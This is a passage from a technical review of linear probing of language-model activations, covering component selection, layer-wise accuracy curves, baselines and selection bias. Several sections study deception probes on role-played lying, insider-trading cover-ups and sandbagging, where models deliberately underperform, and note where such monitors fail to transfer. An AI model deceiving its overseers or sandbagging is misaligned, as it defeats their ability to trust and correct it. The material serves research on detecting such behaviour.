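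| Dataset | First component, answer | Best of five, answer | First component, full stop | Best of five, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1.00 | 1.00 (first) | 0.56 | 0.94 (fourth) |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.98 | 0.98 (first) | 0.99 | 0.99 (first) |
| Cities | 0.99 | 0.99 (first) | 0.51 | 0.97 (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 0.94 | 0.94 (first) | 0.53 | 0.92 (second) |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.87 | 0.87 (first) | 0.87 | 0.87 (first) |
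| EntailmentBank | 0.82 | 0.82 (first) | 0.86 | 0.86 (first) |
| SNLI | 0.77 | 0.77 (first and third) | 0.81 | 0.81 (first) |
| COPA | 0.54 | 0.71 (second) | 0.49 | 0.65 (fifth) |
| RTE | 0.49 | 0.68 (second) | 0.58 | 0.66 (second) |

At the answer word, the first component is the best or ties for best on seven of the nine datasets. One token later, at the full stop, its accuracy is close to chance on three of those seven, and the second or fourth component separates the classes instead. A researcher who kept only the first component at the full stop would conclude that the truth of statements about cities is barely readable there, even though the second component predicts it with 97% accuracy. Keeping five components would be enough to avoid this mistake.

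The lower figures for COPA and RTE are less reliable, because the best of five components will score somewhat above 0.5 by chance.

Schouten and Bloem think the first component fails at the full stop because it finds a direction where the activations vary a lot anyway. Their remedy is to rank directions by how much more the differences vary than the activations do. If the rows of D are the differences and the rows of X are the activations of both sentences in every pair, the directions are the eigenvectors of

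DᵀD − XᵀX

The terms for each sentence's own variance cancel, leaving only the products between the two members of a pair. The top eigenvector is therefore a direction along which the two members tend to take opposite values. At the full stop, this direction reaches 93% on comparisons and Amazon reviews and 99% on cities. The method needs no labels, but it does need pairs, so it can't be used on most refusal or deception data, where prompts don't come in pairs.

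Changing the ranking does not help when the dataset contains a second contrast. In COPA, the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and the two options often also differ in how pleasant they are. For example, when a host serves dinner, the options may be that the guests go hungry or that they are gracious. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme values and found that the top eigenvector separated bad events from good ones. The second eigenvector predicted the correct option with 70% accuracy.

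### Components that transfer to other kinds of deception

A component that separates the training classes may also fail on data from another source. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the components of one deception dataset that still work on others. They trained on role-playing scenarios that give the model an opportunity to lie, and tested on three other datasets:

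- **Insider Trading Report:** the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information.
- **Insider Trading Confirm:** having hidden this earlier, the model is asked to confirm that it did not use any.
- **Sandbagging:** the model is told to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

They used layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where an earlier study had found the best transfer, and averaged the activations over the response. GPT-4o labelled the responses as honest, deceptive or ambiguous. Dropping the ambiguous ones left 59 honest and 172 deceptive role-playing responses for training. They standardised all four datasets with the means and standard deviations of the role-playing data, and computed 100 principal components from that data alone.

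A probe trained on the full role-playing activations reached an AUROC of 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, 0.706 on Insider Trading Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging. When Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on each test dataset itself, using the same 100 components and five-fold cross-validation, it reached 0.950, 0.936 and 0.869. The role-playing probe therefore does worse because of the direction it learns, not because PCA removed the signal.

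They then searched for a better subset of the components:

1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each remaining component in turn, and train a probe on the role-playing data with each enlarged set.
3. Keep the component that most improves the AUROC on four fifths of the target dataset.
4. Repeat until no component improves it by more than 0.001.
5. Test the final probe on the remaining fifth of the target dataset.

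This greedy search kept 15 components on average for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. The table compares the results for the two harder datasets. The third row uses components chosen by a language model.

| Training data and components | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing, greedy selection | 0.929 | 0.832 |
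| Role-playing, 19 chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Target dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Yoo and Skapars also trained probes on the same number of components taken in order of variance. These probes matched the ones trained on greedily selected components on Insider Trading Confirm but did much worse on the other two datasets, so the improvement does not come simply from using fewer dimensions.

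### Why ranking by weight fails

Yoo and Skapars tried two other rankings that would be simpler than a search. Both rank components by the absolute value of a probe's weight on each component, multiplied by that component's standard deviation. The final probe still learns its weights from the role-playing data.

Ranking components by their weights in a role-playing probe gave about the same transfer as using the full activations. The nine components with the largest weights in that probe are all among the first twelve by variance. Some of them contrast an explicit "No" with an admission, or forceful with mild wording. These contrasts may separate honest from deceptive answers in these scenarios but not in others.

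Ranking components by the absolute weights of a probe trained on the target dataset worked well for Insider Trading Report, less well for Insider Trading Confirm, and gave an AUROC below 0.5 on Sandbagging. The top-ranked components separate the target classes best, but they can separate the role-playing classes in the opposite direction. If deceptive role-playing responses score high on a component and deceptive sandbagging responses score low, the weight learned from role-playing has the wrong sign for sandbagging, and the better the component separates the sandbagging classes, the more it lowers the AUROC. Ranking by absolute weight does not exclude such components.

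The greedy search can, because it tests each component with the weights the role-playing data would give it. This also makes its success harder to interpret. If the role-playing labels were random, each weight would have a random sign. About half of the 100 components would still have the right sign for the target dataset, and the search would pick the most useful of them. The held-out AUROC could be well above 0.5 even if the two kinds of deception had nothing in common. Repeating the search with shuffled role-playing labels would show how much of the 0.929 comes from selection alone.

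The selected components give only weak support to the idea of a general deception subspace. Yoo and Skapars reran the search on each complete target dataset to get one fixed set of components for each. Five components appear in two of the three sets, and none appear in all three. Random sets of the same sizes, drawn from 100 components, would have about four such overlaps on average. The selections are also spread over the whole range of variance, with only 3 of the 35 selections among the first ten components.

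### Selection by a language model

The greedy search needs labelled examples from the target dataset, which a researcher may not have. As an alternative, Yoo and Skapars had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge each component from the role-playing data alone. For each component, they gave the model the eight examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component was likely to be for detecting deception in other settings. They instructed it to give low scores to components that reflected surface cues or phrasing tied to one task.

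No component scored above 6. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on the 19 that scored 6 in both of two separate runs. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on Insider Trading Report, which closes 78% of the gap to the greedy selection, and from 0.606 to 0.662 on Sandbagging, which closes 25%. The Sandbagging gain is small, given that an AUROC measured on 246 deceptive and 375 honest responses has a standard error of about 0.02. The 19 components also did better than the 19 with the highest variance on both datasets, and better than the other 81 on all three.

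These comparisons do not show how much the language model's judgement contributed. Most random sets of 19 components would also leave out most of the leading components that the role-playing probe relied on, and this alone might improve transfer. On average, a random set would contain only about two of the nine components with the largest weights. Comparing the chosen 19 with many random sets would test whether the model's judgement improved transfer beyond this effect.

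The ratings are somewhat related to the greedy results. Of the five components that the search selected for two datasets, three had the top score of 6, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. One of these three contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. But another of the five scored only 3, because it contrasts talk of illness or leave with talk of projects. The scores are also inconsistent. Three of the components with the largest role-playing weights all contrast denial with admission, but they scored 3, 4 and 6.

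These results come from one layer of one model and one training dataset with only 59 honest responses. Yoo and Skapars used the same penalty throughout, and tuning it might have improved the probe on the full activations. They described the components from a few extreme examples and did not remove any component during a run to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

They call the greedy result an upper bound on transfer because it uses labels from the target dataset. The bound is only approximate, since a greedy search can miss better combinations. Greedy selection is also not a practical way to build a probe, because a researcher who has those labels can train on them directly, which gave a slightly higher AUROC on both of the harder datasets.

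## What a layer-by-layer accuracy curve shows

Yoo and Skapars ran their whole search at one layer, but most studies train a probe at every layer. The resulting accuracy curve shows at which layers a linear probe can predict the property from the chosen tokens after the chosen preprocessing. Many of these studies take the curve to show where the model works out the property, but it doesn't establish that, because accuracy can rise at a layer for several reasons.

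### Onset, plateau, peak and late decline

The onset of a layer curve is the layer where the score first rises clearly above a baseline. A plateau is a run of layers with nearly equal scores. The peak is the score at the best layer, and a late decline is a drop larger than the noise after the peak.

In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) measured a curve with an unusually clear peak. They used Gemma-4-12B, a Google model that cuts recorded speech into 40-millisecond pieces and treats each as a token. Their probes predicted which of 57 speech sounds a token contained. The macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every sound equal weight, was 0.04 at the embedding, 0.646 at layer 11, 0.13 at layer 24 and 0.08 at layer 48, the last layer. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.015. The data came from 4,620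 recorded sentences, so noise cannot explain the size of the fall after layer 11.

Other curves have a long plateau and no meaningful peak. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case. On a synthetic dataset, its small neural network probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 at several late layers, so choosing one of those layers as the best was arbitrary.

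Rahul and colleagues avoid relying on the peak alone by also reporting the earliest layer within one standard error of it and the range of neighbouring layers that reach at least 95% of the peak score. The 95% rule can mislead when classes are unequal in size. If the larger class makes up 73.2% of the examples and the curve peaks at 77%, a classifier that always predicts the larger class reaches 95% of the peak.

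Papers also define the onset differently. *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the first layer where accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before. This rule misses a curve that climbs from 0.50 to 0.95 in ten equal steps, and it counts a chance fluctuation from 0.50 to 0.55 on a small test set as an onset. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) uses the first layer where the score is at least halfway from chance to its peak, which works for both gradual and sudden rises. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows probes over training checkpoints instead of layers, and requires the score to stay above a threshold for three checkpoints in a row, which excludes isolated spikes.

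A usable rule for layers combines the last two ideas. A property has become readable at layer L if the held-out score at L and at the next two layers (or at all remaining layers, if there are fewer) meets both of these conditions:

1. It beats the strongest baseline by more than two standard errors.
2. It covers at least half the distance from that baseline to the peak.

The baselines should include a classifier that always predicts the larger class, a probe trained on shuffled labels at the same layer, and a classifier that uses only the text. An accuracy of p on n held-out examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).

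### Why accuracy rises from one layer to the next

Let Y be a property of the prompt and Hₗ the activations of all its tokens at layer l. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so

I(Y; Hₗ₊₁) ≤ I(Y; Hₗ)

where I is mutual information. This data processing inequality is the formal version of Alain and Bengio's point that a deeper layer cannot add information about the input. If a probe that sees all the tokens improves with depth, the layers must have put existing information into a form that the probe can use.

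A single unit can make two classes linearly separable without adding information. In the earlier example, no straight line separates (0,0) and (1,1) from (0,1) and (1,0). Suppose a layer adds a third coordinate, c = max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the first two. The score a + b − 2c is then 0 for every point in the first class and 1 for every point in the second. A linear probe can now separate the classes perfectly, even though c is computed entirely from a and b.

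In Gemma-4-12B, for example, Rahul and colleagues measured how much of the variation in pitch a linear probe explained, and found −0.02 at the embedding (slightly worse than always predicting the average) and 0.93 at layer 4. The embedding is a linear projection of the sound wave. Turning a wave upside down leaves its pitch unchanged but reverses the sign of every weighted sum of its values, so a linear probe can read almost no pitch from the embedding. Most of the information was probably already in the embedding, since 40 milliseconds of speech usually contain several vibrations of the voice, but attention to earlier pieces of sound may also have contributed to the rise.

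The inequality does not apply to a single token's activation, because attention can bring in information from other tokens. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained probes on the last token's activation in six models to tell whether a sentence was in English, Spanish, Chinese, French or German. They used 5,000 training and 2,500 validation sentences per language. Accuracy rose by an average of 76.4 percentage points from the embedding to layer 1, from about chance to between 93% and 99.8%. They conclude that the first layer reorganises the activations to separate the languages.

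A simpler explanation is that the last token's embedding contains almost no information about the language. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy at the embedding was exactly 20.0% for each of the five languages, and in OpenMath2-8B it was 0%, 20% or 40%. Five training runs would produce these figures if each probe gave every sentence the same label, which it must do if every sentence ends in the same token. In layer 1, attention gives the last token access to the earlier words, which reveal the language. A probe on the average of all the embeddings could probably identify the language at layer 0, so accuracy would no longer jump between layers 0 and 1.

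Once attention has reached the whole prompt, the amount of information in an activation no longer usefully explains how probe accuracy changes with depth, even for a single token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different activations at the last token, and that training preserves this. In principle, then, that activation determines every property of the prompt, but how easily a probe with limited data can extract those properties changes with depth. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines a measure of information for an observer who must learn from a limited dataset. The data processing inequality does not hold for this measure, so a layer can increase it.

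Preprocessing can also make accuracy rise between layers. Suppose a property lies along a direction that ranks 30th by variance at layer 10 and 10th at layer 14. A probe on the top 16 principal components cannot detect the property at layer 10 but can at layer 14, while a probe on the full activations might do equally well at both. Comparing the two probes' accuracy curves would show that the preprocessing caused the rise.

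### Whether the model computes the property at that layer

A rise in probe accuracy at layer L at the last token has at least two possible explanations. Layer L may compute the property there, or its attention may copy the property from another token where an earlier layer computed it. Probing every token position at layer L − 1 helps distinguish the two. If the probe can already read the property at an earlier token, copying is more likely.

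In Rana's experiments, four models answered 2,256 factual questions with 62 recurring answers, such as countries and languages. For each layer, Rana reduced the last-token activations to 128 components, scaled each component to a variance of 1, and averaged the activations of all training questions that received the same answer. A test question counted as readable if its activation was closest to the average for the answer the model gave.

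| Model | Onset layer | One layer earlier | At the onset | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 | 35% | 74% | 86% |

Shuffled answers gave 6% to 8%, and a representation of the question's spelling gave 11% to 18%. The answer was therefore partly readable before the onset. Rana notes that trained classifiers do not show this sudden jump, so how sudden the jump looks depends partly on the method.

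For questions the model answered wrongly, Rana then added to the activations the difference between the average activation for the right answer and the average for the wrong one. At 90% of the model's depth, this corrected 83% to 97% of answers, while random changes of the same size corrected 2% to 4%. Before the onset, it corrected at most 1%. The size of the change does not explain this difference, because changes of similar size corrected 4% to 16% of answers at or shortly after the onset.

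These interventions give good evidence that the later layers use the information, but they do not show that the onset layer retrieved the fact. Rana suggests that the answer may only reach the last token at that layer and overwrite whatever was there, but did not test this.

Accuracy that stays high after the onset is also weak evidence that the model keeps the same representation across layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) trained probes to sort questions by the kind of thinking they require. Accuracy rose with depth and then stayed high, and the paper concludes from this that the model keeps the structure rather than repeatedly recomputing it. But the paper trained a new probe at each layer, and each probe could have used a different direction. Testing one layer's probe on the activations of later layers would be a more direct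 check.

Layers with similar probe accuracy can respond differently to an intervention, so the height of the curve does not show where an intervention will work best. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* added difference-of-means directions to Qwen3-32B at seven layers while the model wrote follow-up questions. Layers 38, 43 and 45 responded most strongly, and layers 31 and 56 responded much less, although AUROC changed comparatively little over this part of the model.

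### Curves for words, facts and tasks

When the probe reads a word's own token, the curve for word identity is almost the reverse of the one for language identity. *Model Internal Sleuthing* probed 25 models in six languages for each word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense. Linear probes predicted the dictionary form with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, where the activation is still close to the word's embedding. Accuracy then declined, with the worst case being Turkish, where it fell from 0.95 to 0.25. Accuracy for inflection mostly stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at all layers. The accuracy levels for the two tasks are hard to compare because there are thousands of dictionary forms and only a few inflections, but the curves clearly differ in shape.

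Small neural networks lost less accuracy with depth than linear probes did, so part of the decline comes from the information becoming harder to read linearly. A decline in late layers therefore does not show that the model has discarded the information. The decline also need not be steady. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the identity of the current token was hardest to read around the middle of the model, became somewhat easier later, and then became harder again near the end.

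The baseline can also change the shape of a curve, because a probe for part of speech can do well just by recognising the word. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much an activation adds when the probe already has the word's embedding. On this measure, part of speech was accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

For facts and reasoning, Jin and colleagues made an early and broad comparison. They trained probes on nine datasets with nine models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 80% of the examples for training, and found three kinds of curve:

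| Shape of the curve | Datasets (number of examples) |
|---|---|
| Sudden rise, then a plateau | Cities (1,496), STSA film reviews (6,920), IMDb film reviews (2,000), sarcastic headlines (6,000) |
| Stable from the early layers | CommonClaim (6,000), hate speech (6,000) |
| Late rise, low accuracy or a peak in the middle | Counterfact (4,000), StrategyQA (2,290), Coinflip (500) |

The conclusion that models acquire more complex concepts at deeper layers is partly circular, because datasets were classified as easy if probes reached high accuracy on them at early or middle layers, and as complex if they did not. An early plateau in accuracy may mean that the model represents the concept early, or that no layer makes the concept much easier for a probe to detect than the surface wording does.

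The Coinflip test set has only 100 questions, so an accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the exact layer where accuracy peaks is uncertain. The shape of the curve also depends on the prompt. When Jin and colleagues put a random string before each question, accuracy in Gemma-2B rose more slowly with depth.

Comparing many tasks requires many more examples than comparing two classes. *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (Bouwens) used 215 prompts from 16 categories, or about 13 per category, to find which categories become readable earliest in four models. With 13 prompts, one more correct prediction raises a category's accuracy by almost 8 percentage points. Spatial navigation and logical reasoning tended to become readable earlier than other categories, but the detailed order depended on the preprocessing. The ranking from standardised activations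 correlated at only 0.287 with the ranking from raw activations, and at 0.101 with the ranking from activations scaled to unit length. Two unrelated rankings of 16 categories can easily correlate this strongly by chance. Bouwens therefore compares only early, middle and late stages, which is about as much detail as the data allow.

More examples do not help if the classes differ in something other than the property being probed. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. In four of the models, probes with up to 800 examples per copy distinguished the activations of the "honest" copy from those of the "dishonest" one with an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 1, 2 or 3. In the fifth, Pythia-1.4B, the AUROC reached 0.9997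 at layer 23.

This early onset could reflect fine-tuning itself rather than a representation of dishonesty in the first layers. Fine-tuning changes the weights from the first layers onwards, so a probe can detect which copy of the model produced an activation. When Zolfaghari fine-tuned pairs of copies on random data unrelated to honesty, probes separated them with an AUROC of at least 0.99 from layer 1. The direction that separated these copies had a cosine of less than 0.05 with the honesty direction, which Zolfaghari takes as some evidence that the two signals are distinct. This evidence is weak because each pair of copies differs in its own way, so there is little reason to expect their directions to match.

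The probes also failed on reworded versions of questions held out from the same dataset, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.59. Each level of rewording had only 106 questions, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.05, so most of these scores are hard to distinguish from guessing.

### Correctness, knowledge cutoff and refusal in Qwen3-1.7B

Kazei's study shows how different the curves for one model can be under a single procedure. It applies the same steps (standardisation, 16 components, logistic regression) to the embedding and all 28 layers, and compares each probe with four classifiers that never see the activations:

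- **Word counts:** the words and word pairs in the question, weighted so that common ones count less.
- **Simple features:** eight properties of the text, including its length, the number of capitalised words and any year it mentions.
- **Domain:** the simple features plus whether the question is about science, history, culture or cinema.
- **Category:** all of the above plus Kazei's label for the question, which is well known, obscure or after the model's knowledge cutoff.

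The table gives the margin over the best of these prompt-only baselines in percentage points. For the cutoff, it leaves out the last baseline because the category contains the answer. The range covers all layers whose accuracy is within one standard deviation (across the five folds) of the peak.

| What the probe predicts | Questions | Best layer | Range | Peak accuracy | Larger class | Best prompt-only baseline | Margin |
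|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 784 | 18 | 10–28 | 0.824 ± 0.031 | 0.700 | 0.800 | +2.4 |
| Event after the cutoff | 784 | 13 | 10–20 | 0.982 ± 0.005 | 0.622 | 0.952 | +3.0 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 28 | 16–28 | 0.894 ± 0.019 | 0.732 | 0.820 | +7.4 |
| The same, after the cutoff only | 393 | 28 | 20–28 | 0.870 ± 0.022 | 0.626 | 0.774 | +9.6 |
| Correct answer, before the cutoff only | 296 | 18 | 9–28 | 0.848 ± 0.038 | 0.527 | 0.818 | +3.0 |
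| Correct answer, obscure questions only | 153 | 7 | 1–28 | 0.805 ± 0.063 | 0.667 | 0.830 | −2.5 |

At layer 18, the probe for correctness beats a baseline that always guesses the larger class by 12.4 points. The margin falls to 2.4 points when the baseline also uses the question's text and category. That is less than two standard errors (2.7 points), so by the rule above correctness is not readable at any layer.

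This result depends on the model and the questions. Kazei repeated the comparison on PopQA, another set of factual questions, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The margin was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, a larger model from Meta.

The cutoff probe passes the test by layer 10, but nearly every question about a later event names a year, so text features alone reach 95.2% accuracy. Kazei thinks the probe may also recognise the kind of person or event in the question. Because the standard deviation is only half a percentage point, or about four questions, even a tiny decline in accuracy puts a layer outside the range. The narrow range therefore does not mean that accuracy collapses after layer 20.

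The evidence is strongest for refusal. From layer 16 onwards, accuracy is at least 0.875, more than halfway from the word-count baseline of 0.820 to the peak. All 147 refusals concern events after the cutoff, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting only whether an event came after the cutoff. Restricting the data to those events removes this shortcut, and the margin over word counts grows from 7.7 points to 9.6. However, the 7.7-point margin falls to 3.9 with the stricter labels from the second AI grader.

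The refusal peak falls where it does because the last activation is only one linear step from the token scores, and the model's refusals nearly always begin with "As". In a sample from Kazei's intervention tests, all 30 refusals began with a typical refusal opening, compared with 3 of 30 wrong answers. If those shares held for the whole dataset, using only the model's first word would classify about 93% of the 549 questions correctly, slightly more than the probe does. A linear probe should therefore do well at the last layer for any behaviour with a stock opening. The rise in accuracy before that layer is better evidence of when the model settles on refusing.

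Even so, the peak is not always at the last layer. It is also at layer 28 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, but at layer 19 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. The margin is 2.2 points for Llama and 16.3 for Gemma. Llama refuses 97.5% of the questions about later events that it fails to answer, so the date of the event probably predicts refusal so well that the probe can add little.

For obscure questions, the probe scores highest at layer 7, but this does not show that early layers encode whether the model can answer them. There are only 153 such questions, or about 31 in each test fold, and the standard deviation of 0.063 corresponds to about two questions per fold. Every layer from 1 to 28 scores within 0.063 of the peak. Even at layer 7, the best of the 29 layers, the probe does worse than the eight simple text features. Kazei likewise concludes that the peak gives no information about depth.

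A range of one standard deviation is a rough guide and probably includes too many layers. Layers share the same test questions, so a hard fold lowers the score at every layer. Comparing two layers fold by fold cancels much of this shared variation and can detect smaller differences.

### How the choice of tokens changes the curve

Kazei used only the last token of the prompt. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* compares the last token with the average over all tokens, using 64 components at every layer of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The probes distinguish rhetorical questions from requests for information in 4,997 examples from Twitter and 971 from Reddit.

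With difference-of-means directions, averaging over tokens and using only the last token start at about the same AUROC, between 0.60 and 0.65. In deeper layers the last token generally does better and reaches about 0.8. The paper suggests that averaging makes the context available immediately, while the last token needs several layers of attention to collect it. Averaging later becomes a disadvantage because many tokens carry little information about whether the question is rhetorical. Part of the rise in the last-token curve may therefore reflect information arriving from other tokens, as with language identity.

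Trained probes on the last token reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.90 on the Twitter data and 0.80 to 0.85 on the Reddit data. Averaging over tokens did not improve on this, and on the Reddit data its curve fluctuated much more from layer to layer. The small Reddit training set, with 384 examples or six per component, makes any probe less stable, but it is only part of the explanation, because the last-token probes used the same examples and fluctuated less. The Reddit texts are also longer, averaging 58.5 tokens against 38.9, so averaging can dilute the signal more.

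Averaging over fewer tokens gave mixed results. On the Twitter data, difference-of-means directions from the last five or ten tokens, or from the question without its context, sometimes did slightly better at middle layers than directions from the last token alone. On the Reddit data, they were generally less stable and often worse.

Pooling can matter even more when the test data come from another source. In a September 2026 test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, deception probes were trained on 287 role-playing responses and tested on 912 responses from a sandbagging dataset, all at a layer 27.5% of the way through the model. Averaging activations over the whole response gave an AUROC of 0.221, so the probe tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Averaging over only the last four tokens raised the AUROC to 0.577.

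Replacing each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that gave only the chosen answer raised the first probe's figure to 0.428 and lowered the second's to 0.385. This removed both the original reasoning and the formatting, so the test does not show which of these the probes had relied on.

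## Choosing the layer and the number of components together

A probe can score highest at an early, middle or late layer, depending on the model. One forum study used 32 contrast pairs to train probes to recognise prompts that push a model to underperform on purpose. One prompt in each pair included a warning that the model's deployment depended on not appearing too capable, and the other was a similar question phrased casually. Five-fold cross-validation accuracy peaked at layer 30 of 32 in Mistral-7B (96%), layer 4 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B (90%) and layer 12 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B (92%).

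The study suggests that different training may lead models to represent this intention at different depths, but its sample is too small to show that. With 64 prompts, each prompt changes the measured accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, and an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3.8 points. Many layers could therefore be as good as the one that scored highest. The study also concludes that late-layer probes are more robust, because the Mistral probe raised false alarms on 3% of prompts, compared with 22% and 25% for the other two. But each layer comes from a different model, so the model could explain the difference.

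In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), probes for harmful content had an AUROC of at least 0.94 at every layer except layer 2, so which layer scored best also matters little there.

Some differences between models in which layer is best seem real. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The best layer was the last one in all three GPT-2 models they tested, and between 46% and 75% of the way through the other eight models. All three GPT-2 models are unlikely to share the last layer as their best by chance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found the same best layer in the base and chat versions of every model family it tested, which would also be surprising if the best layer were determined by noise.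 However, its search began with every fifth layer, and such agreement is more likely when fewer layers are compared.

### Why the highest score is too high

The measured accuracy at a layer is its true accuracy plus an error that depends on which examples are in the data. Picking the layer with the highest measured accuracy favours layers where this error is positive. Suppose 29 layers all have a true accuracy of 85%, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 29 measurements will average about 89%, which is 4 points above the true accuracy.

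Real layers are tested on the same questions, so their errors are correlated. If the errors of every pair of layers have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because the shared part of the error moves all the layers' scores together and averages to zero. With ρ = 0.9, the 4-point excess falls to 1.3 points.

Researchers often choose the number of components and the penalty along with the layer, which multiplies the number of candidates. The table gives the average excess in percentage points when all candidates are equally good and the standard error is 2 points.

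| What the researcher chooses | Candidates | Independent errors | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer (29) | 29 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Layer and k (6 values) | 174 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Layer, k and penalty (5 values) | 870 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

Testing thirty times as many candidates raises the excess by less than 60%. The amount of test data matters more, since using four times as many examples halves the excess. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) adds that the excess also depends on how far the best candidate is truly ahead of the rest. A layer that is far better than all the others will score highest despite the noise, so its score is almost unbiased.

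The same bias affects comparisons between two maxima. Kazei notes that the probe's score is the best of 29 layers while the baseline's is the best of only four classifiers, so the margin would average slightly above zero even if the activations added nothing. Kazei therefore warns against reading much into margins of a couple of points, which is about the size of the 2.4-point margin for correctness. The margin for refusal is well above that, at 7.4 points.

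### How large the bias is in practice

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured the bias for probes that predict properties of a word's spelling, such as its last letter. They tested 12 layers in each of 16 models, with 800 examples per task. For each test fold, they chose the layer by its score on the other folds. The highest score over all layers exceeded this method's score by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

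Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, found a larger gap in models of electrical brain recordings. They compared the highest test score over a model's layers with the test score of the layer that did best on separate validation data. The difference averaged 0.034 over 36 combinations of model, dataset and starting weights, and reached 0.191. In 9 of the 36, an intermediate layer chosen on the test data seemed to beat the output layer, but one chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below the output layer. For one model, the intermediate layer's score went from 0.006 above the output layer's to 0.139 below it.

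Selection bias explains only part of these gaps. They also grow when the layer chosen on the validation data is truly worse on the test data, which is likely when the two sets differ. One of the datasets, on Alzheimer's disease, has only four people in its test set, so a layer that suits the people in the validation set may not suit them. Probes for language models can have the same problem when the validation and test prompts come from different sources.

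Cho and colleagues chose the layer and the number of dimensions together and checked for selection bias in two models. The difference between the ordinary estimate and an unbiased one was +0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2 Large. Selection bias should always inflate the ordinary estimate, so the opposite signs suggest that at least one of these differences is mostly noise.

### Selecting inside the training folds

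The remedy is to choose the layer, k and penalty without the examples that provide the reported score. When data are scarce, nested cross-validation does this with one loop inside another:

1. Divide the examples into five outer folds, keeping variants of the same question together.
2. Set one outer fold aside and divide the other four into three inner folds.
3. For every combination of layer, k and penalty, fit the standardisation, PCA and probe on two inner folds and score them on the third. Rotate the folds and average the three scores.
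4. Choose the combination with the highest average, using a rule for ties that was fixed in advance.
5. Refit that combination on all four folds and score it once on the outer fold.
6. Repeat with each outer fold set aside, and report the average of the five outer scores along with the five chosen combinations.

With 870 combinations, nested cross-validation takes 13,050 fits in the inner loop, compared with 4,350 for ordinary five-fold cross-validation. The language model runs only once, because all the fits use saved activations. PCA also needs to run only once per layer and split, because the first 16 components of a 64-component PCA are the same as those of a 16-component PCA.

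With more data, one split into training, validation and test sets is enough. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which probes for upcoming events in stories, tunes the penalty over five values and picks the layer with the best average validation score. It breaks exact ties in favor of the stronger penalty and the earlier layer.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that the outer score describes the whole selection procedure rather than a single probe. The procedure may choose a different layer in each of the five outer folds. To get one probe for later use, the researcher runs the inner selection once more on all the data. The guide also warns that nesting cannot correct wrong labels, unrepresentative data or an outer split that separates related examples.

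*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that the second loop is usually not worth the computation when choosing between types of classifier. This is reasonable if the goal is only to pick a good layer, because a bias that inflates every candidate's accuracy by about the same amount has little effect on which layer scores highest. The second loop is still needed when a study reports the selected layer's accuracy, because the bias inflates that figure too.

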